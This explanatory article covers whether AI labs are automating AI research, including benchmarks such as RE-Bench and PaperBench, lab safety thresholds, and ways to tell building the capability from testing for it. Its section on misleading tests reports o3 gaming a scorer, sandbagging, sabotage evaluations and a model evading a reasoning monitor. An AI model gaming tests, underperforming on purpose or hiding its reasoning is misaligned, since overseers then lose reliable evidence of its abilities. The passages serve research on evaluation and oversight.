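# Whether AI labs are automating AI research, and how to tell building that capability from testing for it

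## What automating AI research means

Automating AI research means having AI systems do the work of improving AI systems. This work, called AI research and development (AI R&D), includes choosing ideas, writing code, running training and analysing results. Until recently, people did nearly all of it. AI agents, models that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a code editor, now do a growing part of it at the largest developers. Several of these companies say they are building systems that will do research with little supervision. Nearly all of them also test their models for this ability because they regard it as a danger sign. Building the ability and testing for it can look alike from outside, because in both cases a lab gives a model research problems and records how well it does.

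### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model close to the best anyone can build at the time. It starts as a neural network, a huge set of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, developers run text and other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. Post-training turns the result into a usable assistant or agent. Developers show it examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and they reinforce whatever earns a high score. They then run the model for users, a stage called inference.

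Most of the research goes into deciding what the main training run should contain. A researcher has an idea, such as a way for the network to relate distant parts of a text using less computation, and tries it on a small model. If it helps there, the team tries it on a larger one, and if it still helps, they add it to the main run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the supporting work: writing evaluations to judge the change, building infrastructure to test it at scale, and catching bugs and misbehaviour during training. A failure at any of these steps can delay the rest.

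Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers how they spent their time. They thought forming hypotheses and planning were vital, but their accounts suggest that this work took relatively little time. Coding and debugging mattered as much and took far longer, even for senior researchers. One participant had spent at least a month implementing variants of a single technique.

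Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* separates engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) from research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, deciding what to try next). Anthropic says its model Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still falls well short of them at choosing goals in both engineering and research.

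### A task list and a scale

Two broad categories are too coarse for tracking how far automation has gone. Forecasters have mostly relied on stand-ins, such as the computing power that goes into training, or the length of the software tasks that models can finish. In June 2026 three researchers proposed something more direct in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI is a research institute that studies trends in AI, and O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy, task by task. Its entry closest to an AI researcher includes tasks as vague as developing solutions that involve hardware and software. The Epoch list breaks the job into more than sixty tasks under six headings, which OpenAI, when it applied the list to its own logs, put roughly as follows:

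- Decide: what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications
- Build: code and datasets
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving
- Analyse: experiments, models, deployment, outside work
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status, decisions

"Run" has three subcategories: keeping large clusters of machines healthy and busy, keeping the live service stable, and monitoring runs. A big training run can go wrong in many ways. For example, a bad batch of data may make the prediction error jump, or a faulty machine may stall thousands of others. Somebody has to notice the problem, find the cause and get the run working again, perhaps by returning to a copy saved a few hours earlier.

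Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. The last column below illustrates the scale for monitoring a run, with examples that do not come from Epoch.

| Rating | What AI contributes | Monitoring a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | An engineer watches the charts and reads the logs alone. |
| 1 | Marginal help with lookups, brainstorming or polish | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means. |
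| 2 | Real speed-ups on parts of the task; the human drives and reviews everything | AI summarises the night's logs. The engineer checks the summary and looks for the fault. |
| 3 | Large chunks under close direction; the human makes the calls | The engineer tells an agent to test two suspected causes, then picks the fix. |
| 4 | Most of the task from a high-level request; the human supervises and approves | An agent with the instruction "keep this run healthy" traces a jump in error to corrupt data and proposes a restart. The engineer approves it. |
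| 5 | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | The agent finds the fault, repairs it and restarts the run. The engineer may read about it in the morning. |

A case from Anthropic rates about 4. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it some text and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic says such work normally takes two or three days. A person still noticed the problem and assigned it to Claude.

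A high rating on one task is a poor guide to performance on a related task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up from November, estimates that agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 35% of the time at launching them. A claim that AI "does research" at a lab therefore means little unless it specifies the tasks.

Epoch AI's researchers call the ratings quite subjective, and Epoch AI notes in its newsletter that such posts give only their authors' views. The task list is also based on how people work today. AI systems may not need to write each other memos, for instance, and they might make progress in ways that resemble no human workflow. No one knows which of the sixty-odd tasks would have to reach 5 before overall progress sped up sharply, so an average score is hard to interpret.

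### From faster coding to recursive self-improvement

Automated AI research here means AI R&D in which AI systems do the tasks with little or no human work on each one. That is a 5 on Epoch's scale, or a 4 if the approval is a formality. The term applies task by task, so a lab can automate the monitoring of its runs and still leave the choice of experiments to people.

An automated AI researcher is a system meant to carry out whole research projects under light human supervision. It has to choose an approach, run the experiments, judge whether to believe the results and decide what to do next. OpenAI distinguishes it from an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

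Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds it up further. In its November report, OpenAI defines RSI more loosely, as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. Under that definition, even an ordinary coding assistant contributes somewhat. Anthropic uses the phrase more strictly, for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says nobody has reached that point yet. Two labs in the same position could therefore disagree about whether RSI has begun.

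The loop can run through a whole organisation of people, agents, automated graders and data centres, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, and does not require a program that rewrites its own code. A loop exists when the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next, so a rise in AI's share of the work does not by itself show that there is one. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) makes the same distinction. An agent that discovers a more efficient training method has improved a product, but the process that found the method may be no more efficient than before.

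Academic usage is even looser. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) classifies 1,250 papers on AI systems that improve themselves or their outputs. It separates bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard or the way it improves. Nearly all the papers describe the bounded kind, typically with an automatic score and a human who audits the outcome. The survey is weakest on the most advanced work because it had access only to what the big labs publish.

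Faster coding is the usual source of confusion. The phrase RSI "erupted on social media", according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, after Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging eight times as much code as in 2024. Anthropic itself calls that figure almost certainly an overstatement of the true gain in productivity. But suppose it were exact. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the effect on the whole job. If coding takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, then

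overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If coding takes up half the time in AI research and becomes eight times faster, the research as a whole goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because the other half of the work would still take as long as before. Something similar has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became the new bottleneck once agents produced more code.

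Computing power also limits the pace of AI research, because researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine a company that replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, all thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times the mental labour. The researchers guessed that AI progress might go 2 to 20 times faster, and most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. The interviews, held in March 2024, covered only five people recruited through the interviewers' own contacts, so they can't settle the number. Still, the gap between 900 and 20 shows why we need separate terms for speed on tasks and end-to-end acceleration, which is a rise in the overall pace of AI progress.

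### Forecasting, testing, using, building

A lab can deal with AI systems' ability to do AI research in four ways. One is to forecast it, by estimating when systems will have it and what would follow. Forecasting requires no work on the systems themselves, though a forecast may well influence what the lab does next.

An AI company can test whether a model is able to automate AI research. Such a test is a capability evaluation, which is run to find out what a model can do, not to improve it. Doing it properly requires elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or extra training to get the model to show its full ability. The company often uses the result to judge whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. The threshold is based on a threat model, a stated, step-by-step account of how the capability could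 lead to harm.

A lab can use the capability in its daily work. Internal use means any use a lab makes of its own models in its work, including models it has not released. An engineer who lets an agent watch a training run overnight is using the capability, whether or not the lab set out to create it.

A lab can also deliberately build the ability to automate AI research, by training models for research tasks or by designing the systems of agents and tools that would carry out projects. Building and using this ability both count as pursuit, meaning work whose aim or direct effect is to give systems a capability or to put it to use. Such work is still pursuit when the motive is good. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be a safety researcher, and using AI systems to research how to make AI safe and controllable is called automated alignment research. Much of the skill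 involved is the same as in other AI research.

OpenAI has all four relations at once. It says it is building an automated AI researcher and has set a target date of March 2028. Its staff use agents throughout the day. Forethought notes that OpenAI's safety framework has treated AI-driven acceleration of AI research as potentially dangerous since 2023. It is therefore more useful to ask about a particular project than to ask whether a company is "for" or "against" automating research.

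### The feedback argument

The idea that machines might improve machines is about as old as the computer. Owen quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would converse with each other "to sharpen their wits". The classic statement is an essay by the mathematician I. J. Good, usually dated 1965. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

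Current versions of Good's argument require a less capable system than his did. A system that could do the work of today's AI researchers might be enough to start the loop, even if it were mediocre at everything else.

The word "unquestionably" now seems too strong. A machine that can design a better one does not guarantee acceleration, since each further improvement may be harder to find than the last. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky framed the问题 as one of returns, meaning how much extra thinking power results from a given investment of thinking power. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the balance as a reproduction number, a term borrowed from epidemiology. Improvement sustains itself only when a small gain in research ability raises further productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of progress. On this model, no particular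 level of intelligence triggers the explosion, and a very capable system could be below the threshold if research were getting harder fast enough. Whether today's labs are above or below it is an empirical question.

Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 transcripts, was that it would amplify all the other risks. In 17, interviewees feared that development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Of the 182 researchers invited, these 25 agreed to take part. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

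Most participants expected a similar path: AI would first speed up researchers' coding, then take over pieces of research while people set the direction, and finally run complete research cycles. They disagreed about how hard the last stage would be. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw no major obstacles, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need new ideas to overcome. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Sixteen transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, often about computing power, but only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement altogether.

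Participants also offered several explanations for their disagreement, all of which could be true. People at the labs said they held their view because they had seen earlier objections fail first-hand. Sceptics replied that labs answer to investors and have reason to over-promise, and some lab staff conceded that believers tend to leave academia for the labs.

The 20 out of 25 figure doesn't come from a representative sample of the field. Field and colleagues recruited participants through papers on the subject, relevant workshops and personal referrals, which favours people already interested in the question. Only one author coded the themes. Their working definition was also broad, covering any AI system able to "meaningfully contribute" to the development of frontier models. Today's coding agents meet that definition, so a participant could expect such systems without expecting an intelligence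 explosion.

The paper gives two different counts on secrecy. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected labs to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use. In the results, half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep research-capable models internal, and a fifth expected public release. The reasons for keeping models internal were mostly commercial: a released model also helps competitors, and computing power used to serve customers is not available for research.

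## How labs test whether a model can do AI research

Evaluators usually test a model's research ability in six steps. They choose tasks, measure how well people do them, get the model to perform at its best, score its work, compare the score with a threshold and decide how to respond. RE-Bench, a benchmark that Wijk and colleagues published in 2024, shows the first four steps in unusual detail. It comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind later used RE-Bench to judge whether one of its models had crossed a threshold.

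### Choosing the tasks

RE-Bench has seven tasks in research engineering, the practical side of AI research. For each task, METR supplies a computer with at least one graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing), a starting point that works badly or not at all, and an instruction to improve on it.

| Task | The job | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a script that trains a language model, without changing what it does | Running time |
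| Optimize a kernel | Write a faster low-level GPU program for a set calculation | Running time |
| Fix embedding | Repair a language model whose table of word representations has become scrambled | Prediction error |
| Scaling law experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger one | Distance from the best settings |
| Restricted architecture | Build a language model without some of the basic operations that normal designs rely on | Prediction error |
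| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn GPT-2, a small model from 2019, into a chatbot | Share of comparisons won against other versions |
| Scaffolding for Rust | Write prompts and code that help an older model solve programming contests in the language Rust | Share of problems solved |

A program can score all of these tasks without a human judge. An expert can make progress in a working day, and there is nearly always room to improve. In most of the tasks, the person or model doing the work can also run the scorer to check their progress. The exception is the scaling law experiment, where the score stays hidden until the end.

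The tasks also leave out choices that researchers in a real lab have to make themselves, because METR has already decided what the problem is, why it is worth solving and how to tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Human attempts and the scale

METR asked 61 people with experience in machine learning to try the tasks for eight hours at a time, and collected 71 attempts. They made measurable progress in 82% of the attempts, and matched or beat METR's strong reference solution in 24%.

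Running times, prediction errors and contest results don't add up, so METR converts each to a common scale. The starting solution scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1. If *x* is the measured result, then

score = (*x* − *x*<sub>start</sub>) / (*x*<sub>reference</sub> − *x*<sub>start</sub>).

METR takes the logarithm of running times before scoring them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a script takes 8 minutes at the start and 2 minutes in the reference solution. Cutting the time to 4 minutes scores (ln 4 − ln 8) / (ln 2 − ln 8) = 0.5. Cutting it to 1 minute scores 1.5, so a solution can score above the reference's 1. With the logarithm, each halving of the time adds the same amount to the score. With plain minutes, going from 8 to 4 would add 0.67 and going from 2 to 1 only 0.17, although the second is probably harder.

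A score of 1 is harder to reach than "human level" suggests. About three quarters of the expert attempts scored lower after a full day, so a model that averages 1 is doing better than most of the people METR recruited, on these tasks and with that much time.

The result depended on how much time each side had. METR's agents ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. With two hours in total, the best agents scored about four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, the people scored about twice as high as the best agent. Both sides' 32 hours were split across separate attempts. METR took the best of several eight-hour attempts by different people and the best of many shorter runs by the agents.

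Agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person. Two hours into a task, many of the experts were still learning the code. After that they built on what they had learned, while the agents gained much less from extra time. There were exceptions, such as an agent that wrote a faster kernel than any of the experts who tried that task. Depending on the time allowed, the same experiment could fairly be reported as a win for AI or for humans, which is a good reason to ask for the time budget whenever a lab reports a comparison with people.

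### Getting the model to do its best

A language model on its own only produces text. To work on a task, it needs a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the results and records what it has tried. Building the scaffold and choosing how many attempts to allow are both part of elicitation. An evaluator who does elicitation badly will underestimate what the model can do.

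MLE-bench, which Chan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024, shows how much the number of attempts can affect an agent's results. It consists of 75 contests from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and compares agents with the people who originally entered. With one attempt per contest, o1-preview did well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of them. When it had eight attempts per contest and only the best counted, it did so in 34.1%.

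Repeated attempts matter most for tasks a model rarely solves. If an agent has a 3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.97<sup>*n*</sup>. This is 26% for ten attempts and 90% for 75. An evaluator who stops at ten will most likely report that the model can't solve the problem. In its cybersecurity tests, Google gave models from the Gemini 2.0 generation 10 to 30 attempts per challenge, and gave Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts, to catch successes this rare.

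Counting the best of many attempts is a fair test if someone could tell which attempt was best. On most RE-Bench tasks the agent can see its own score, so keeping the best run is realistic. But a researcher with sixteen promising results and no scorer may have to spend most of their effort working out which one is real.

In an October 2024 review of its first year of testing under its safety policy, Anthropic said that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step before it answers). Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models as a result. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly so that its staff wouldn't have to rush elicitation.

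For most dangerous abilities, a company has to worry that outsiders will work harder to draw out the ability than its own testers did. Google argues that AI research is an exception, because no outside group is likely to put significantly more effort into it than a frontier lab already does. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore allows the company to use its own progress as evidence alongside the tests. The argument is convincing about outsiders but less so about Google itself, which may get more out of the same model six months later with better scaffolds, so a safety margin has to cover that possible gain.

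### From a score to a decision

Google leaves this margin by setting an alert threshold somewhat below the level of ability it considers dangerous. A model that crosses the threshold might reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment, so Google examines it more closely and prepares a response.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports results on five of the seven RE-Bench tasks, omitting the GPT-2 and Rust tasks because they need internet access. Google kept METR's scaffold almost unchanged and collected 24 two-hour runs of each task. To estimate what the model could achieve in 32 hours, it repeatedly drew 16 runs at random and noted the best score in each draw. It then used the spread of those best scores to calculate a confidence interval, a technique called bootstrapping. For the scaling law experiment, Google used the average score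 instead, because the agent can't see its score on that task and so can't choose its best run.

Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on the scaling law experiment and on Optimize LLM Foundry, and about the same as them on the other three tasks. Its combined score was still "substantially below the alert threshold", and the company concluded that the model had reached neither of Google's levels for AI research.

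Low scores can also come from broken tests, so Google staff, helped by Gemini, checked samples of the transcripts for problems such as faulty tool calls and error messages from the test environment. Outside testers examined whether the model could sabotage AI research while appearing to help with it. They found it better at this than earlier Gemini models but unable to carry out complicated sabotage consistently.

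RE-Bench covers a small part of what AI researchers do, so a model that does poorly on it is unlikely to be speeding up AI research much. Google could therefore take reassurance from its RE-Bench results in November 2025. A high score would have been harder to interpret, because a model that does well on RE-Bench might be speeding up AI research a lot or hardly at all.

Scores have kept rising since. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported in February 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro had improved at AI research, with some impressive individual results, but judged the model too inconsistent. Google has also moved to its own, much larger version of RE-Bench, with 74 tasks, so one or two lucky results are less likely to decide the average. A high score still doesn't by itself show that a model can do AI research, because a model can be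 good at 74 well-defined tasks and still be poor at deciding which task to do.

### Tests closer to a lab's own work

Other benchmarks try to get closer to what researchers do. PaperBench, which Starace and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, asks an agent to reproduce the results of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference. The agent gets the paper but not the original code, so it has to work out the methods, write the programs and run the experiments. OpenAI and the papers' authors divided the work into 8,316 small requirements, and another language model marks each one as met or not. The best agent in the original study, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%. On a three-paper subset, machine-learning PhDs scored 41% after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 scored 27%.

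PaperBench covers more of the research process than RE-Bench, but its score is less trustworthy. RE-Bench measures results such as running time, while PaperBench relies on a language model's judgment, which may accept code that looks right but is wrong. Reproducing a paper also leaves out an important difficulty of the original research, because the agent knows in advance that the idea works.

OpenAI has also built private tests from its own history. In one, a model has to make the same code change that an OpenAI employee once made, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Another, called OpenAI-Proof Q&A, consists of 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The model gets the code and records from the time and has to find the cause. GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved about 2% of them.

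Such tests have two advantages over public ones. The answers are not on the internet, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training, and the problems actually slowed a lab down. But nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the tests. Anthropic has also combined public and private tests. Its May 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models includes the harder part of a public benchmark of software bugs, a data-cleaning task from METR, and an internal suite with problems in GPU kernels and time series forecasting.

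### The thresholds

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have set their capability thresholds for AI research at quite different levels.

| Company | Level | What would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | An impact "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | A "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
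| Google | Acceleration level 1 | Use of the model to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google | Automation level 1 | Ability to "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost |
| Anthropic | Automated R&D | Ability to "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", within a factor of five on cost, or a doubled rate of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation |

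OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two risk levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped distinguishing between "low" and "medium" risk and kept only the two upper levels, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. OpenAI said in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

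OpenAI illustrates the speed condition for Critical with the step from its o1 model to o3. A step of that size would have to take about four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace. The other condition, a "superhuman" research scientist, is vaguer. Models already outdo people at many narrow tasks, and *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a blog post, points out that OpenAI gives no criterion for when such a scientist has arrived. The post also says OpenAI hasn't defined which safeguards would be good enough at Critical. High has a similar problem, because how much an assistant helps depends on what researchers do with it, and no benchmark measures that.

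OpenAI concluded in August 2025, largely from tests like the ones above, that GPT-5 had not reached High. According to the post on OpenAI's red line, the system card for a later model, GPT-5.5, listed outside evaluators for every tracked category except self-improvement. Government institutes and private firms had tested the model's biological and cyber abilities.

**Google.** The current wording comes from version 3.1 of Google's framework, published in April 2026. The acceleration level is unusual because it describes something that has already happened, so a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress but that Google had not yet used would not meet it. The automation level describes an ability, though "any team" could mean every team at Google or just one.

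Google recommends stronger protection against model theft at the automation level than at the acceleration level. It expects acceleration to come from models built into a company's working systems, so a thief who took only the model would get less of the benefit. A model that fully automates research would be worth much more on its own.

Most of the recent changes concern models that Google uses itself. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach its research levels. Previously it required them only before an outside launch. Version 3.1 now refers to "high-risk" internal deployments and states that further development does not depend on assessing deployment safeguards. It also adds a lower, tracked level for models that might be able to evade oversight.

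Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) separately assesses how far AI has automated the company's research. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration, but it did find that AI is taking over some components of the work, with people still involved. Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the levels for cyberattacks, biological information and evading oversight. Neither of the AI research levels is on that list in the summary Mowshowitz quotes from the report.

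In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two. The lower level, AI R&D-4, covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the upper level covered models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6, then its strongest model, did not cross AI R&D-4, but said that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

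Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and has a single threshold for automated R&D, much closer to the old upper level than to the lower one. A model that could replace every junior researcher but none of the senior ones would have crossed the old lower level, AI R&D-4, but might well not cross the new threshold. A separate threshold now covers part of what the lower level did. It applies to misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, meaning systems with enough access and ability to plausibly carry out serious sabotage. Anthropic notes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more measurable thresholds.

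In April 2026 Anthropic also clarified that doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years' progress in one, because readers had interpreted the earlier wording in two ways. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily meet the threshold.

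To apply this test, Anthropic compares progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, because more people or computing power could produce a similar jump. The longer AI has been helping with research, the harder it gets to say what would have happened without it.

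Anthropic does not commit to stopping when a model crosses the threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, explains that since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company has committed to pursuing goals on a public roadmap. These include ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of its own AI development, which AI would search for signs of trouble. Anthropic says the goals are "not hard commitments". It does promise an outside review of its risk report if the report covers such a model and the public version omits important information. It also promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

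Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude was weak at choosing research goals, so it seems Claude could not have fully replaced the company's research staff at the time. This does not settle the question about the rate of progress.

The three companies could see the same speedup in AI progress and report different results. If automation made progress three times as fast, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, but OpenAI would not have met the speed condition for its Critical threshold. Google would have to decide whether three times is "substantial". The companies also measure from different baselines. A reader who learns that a model is "below the threshold" therefore needs to know which company's threshold was used, and which version.

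### How the tests mislead

The most pressing problem is that models become too good for the tests. Low scores on a benchmark like RE-Bench can rule out a dangerous ability, but once models do well, the company has to find harder tasks or other kinds of evidence to rule it out. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated research tests that they no longer helped to rule out AI R&D-4. Publishing a benchmark may make models outgrow it sooner, since it gives developers something to aim at.

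Companies have responded by relying more on overall judgement, which they form by asking their own staff what the model can do and looking at how the work is going. Mowshowitz sees the same trend at all three companies. He thinks this approach works if a company has a strong safety culture and fails completely if its leaders only want to look responsible. The decisions so far have seemed reasonable to him. But a judgement is much harder for outsiders to check than a score, and it comes from people whose company wants to release the model.

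Well-defined tasks make a model look better at research than it is. Every RE-Bench task has a clear goal and a score, and someone has checked that a better score is possible. A real project may lack all three. A model that is excellent at speeding up training scripts might spend weeks on one that nobody needs. Scores can also be inflated if a model saw material about the task in training. Kaggle contests, for example, have public discussions and winning solutions that the model may have read.

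Some models raise their scores by cheating. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had exploited flaws in the scoring, or otherwise got around the task, in about 30% of its RE-Bench runs. In one case it found the answer the scorer had already computed and submitted that. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would mistake this for excellent engineering. Discarding the cheating runs doesn't fully solve the problem, because those runs don't show how well the model can do the task.

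Weak elicitation, by contrast, makes a model look less able than it is. This matters most when a score falls just below a threshold, where allowing 75 attempts instead of ten, or using a better scaffold, could change the decision. It is safest to assume that a published score is a lower bound on what the model can do with better elicitation, provided the model didn't get the score by cheating.

A model may also detect that it is being tested. If it can infer that a high score would lead to restrictions, it may have a reason to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Google checked the Gemini 3 Pro transcripts for sandbagging, automatically and by hand. It found none, though in several places the model showed awareness of being in an artificial environment.

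According to Mowshowitz, awareness of being tested is much higher in Gemini 4 Argon, and he finds evidence both for and against this awareness having much effect on the results. In reasoning he quotes, Argon decides not to tamper with a compiler, the program that turns code into something a machine can run, because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. That was the right choice, but the reason for it might not apply if the model thought nobody was writing a paper.

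Checks for sandbagging depend heavily on reading what a model writes while it reasons. Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but when it has an incentive to evade a monitor that reads its reasoning, it can often do so, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. This drop in performance makes it harder for a model to secretly do something difficult, but it offers no protection against sandbagging, because a sandbagging model is already trying to score low.

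## How to tell building the capability from testing for it

Testing a model's research ability and building an AI researcher can involve the same tasks, model and scores, so we have to look at what people do before and after the run. The six questions below help with that, though a lab can answer any of them truthfully and still leave a misleading impression.

### 1. What aim does the lab state?

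A lab that says it is making a system to carry out research is probably building the capability, while saying it wants to know whether a model has reached a capability threshold suggests testing. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the company Recursive, is very open about building. He writes in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that he thinks humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI, so he wants to help make it as safe and beneficial as possible. His motive is safety, but his aim is still to build the capability. Motive and aim are easy to confuse, especially when a lab talks mostly about its motive.

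Companies' statements are also hard to interpret because they define recursive self-improvement so differently. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) charts the terms writers have used since Good's essay and finds that later writers never adopted most of them. A lab that denies working on recursive self-improvement may only mean that people still supervise the work. A company looking for investors, by contrast, has an incentive to overstate its progress and may call a coding tool an automated researcher.

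### 2. Do the results change the model's weights, training data or tools?

During a test, the model's weights (the adjustable numbers in its network) usually stay fixed. If the lab uses the results to improve the weights, the training data or the agent's tools, it is building the capability. Fixed weights don't prove that a lab is only testing, because an agent can also become a better researcher by adapting its own harness, the software around the model, while it is in use. Chen and colleagues also count systems that do this.

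Building the capability can also involve measurement. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes A-Evolve-Training, an AI system designed to improve a language model with 30 billion weights. Over four rounds, it tried different training techniques and used the results to adjust its approach to the next experiments. This modestly improved the model's benchmark performance. The project depended on measuring the model, but it was clearly building the capability rather than testing for it.

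Building the capability can look like testing for it when the team changes the model later. Suppose a team tests a frozen model in March, reads its failed attempts in April, and writes training examples in May that correct the same mistakes. Someone who looks only at the work from March will see only a test.

### 3. Does the lab keep the output and use it in its own research?

A research task produces code, trained models and occasionally a good idea, as well as a score. An evaluator may store these outputs as a record. A lab that adds them to its own codebase, or lets the agent move on to real projects, is using the capability, which counts as pursuing it.

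In METR's RE-Bench study, an AI agent wrote a faster kernel than any of the experts did. A lab would be wasteful to discard a kernel that fast, but if it merges the kernel into its training code, that test result becomes a small piece of automated AI research. Using one result this way doesn't make the whole test a building project, but a lab that fills its "test" with problems it needs solved anyway is doing more than testing.

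A "yes" here is stronger evidence than a "no", because developers could work on a new research agent for months before it produces anything worth keeping.

### 4. Who commissions and owns the work?

Safety teams, government institutes and outside evaluators usually want to measure what a model can do, while the team responsible for the next model usually wants to make it better. But a team's name can be misleading, since product teams often run genuine tests, and a safety team may train research agents in the hope that they will do safety research.

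Knowing who receives the results and who can reuse the tasks helps distinguish building the capability from testing for it. If the lab owns the tasks, another team can train on them later. This is much harder when an outside evaluator keeps the tasks private and returns only the scores, but a lab that runs the model on its own servers may still be able to log the instructions the model receives.

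### 5. Does a higher score trigger safeguards, or count as a milestone?

A lab is using a score as a safety test when the result leads it to tighten security or delay a release, and as a development goal when it sets the score as a target for its researchers. In AI research, a lab can easily use the same score for both. Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, described agents that build their own successors as "an explicit and public milestone on the roadmap of every frontier AI lab" in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published in February 2026. Most of those labs also have safety thresholds for a similar capability.

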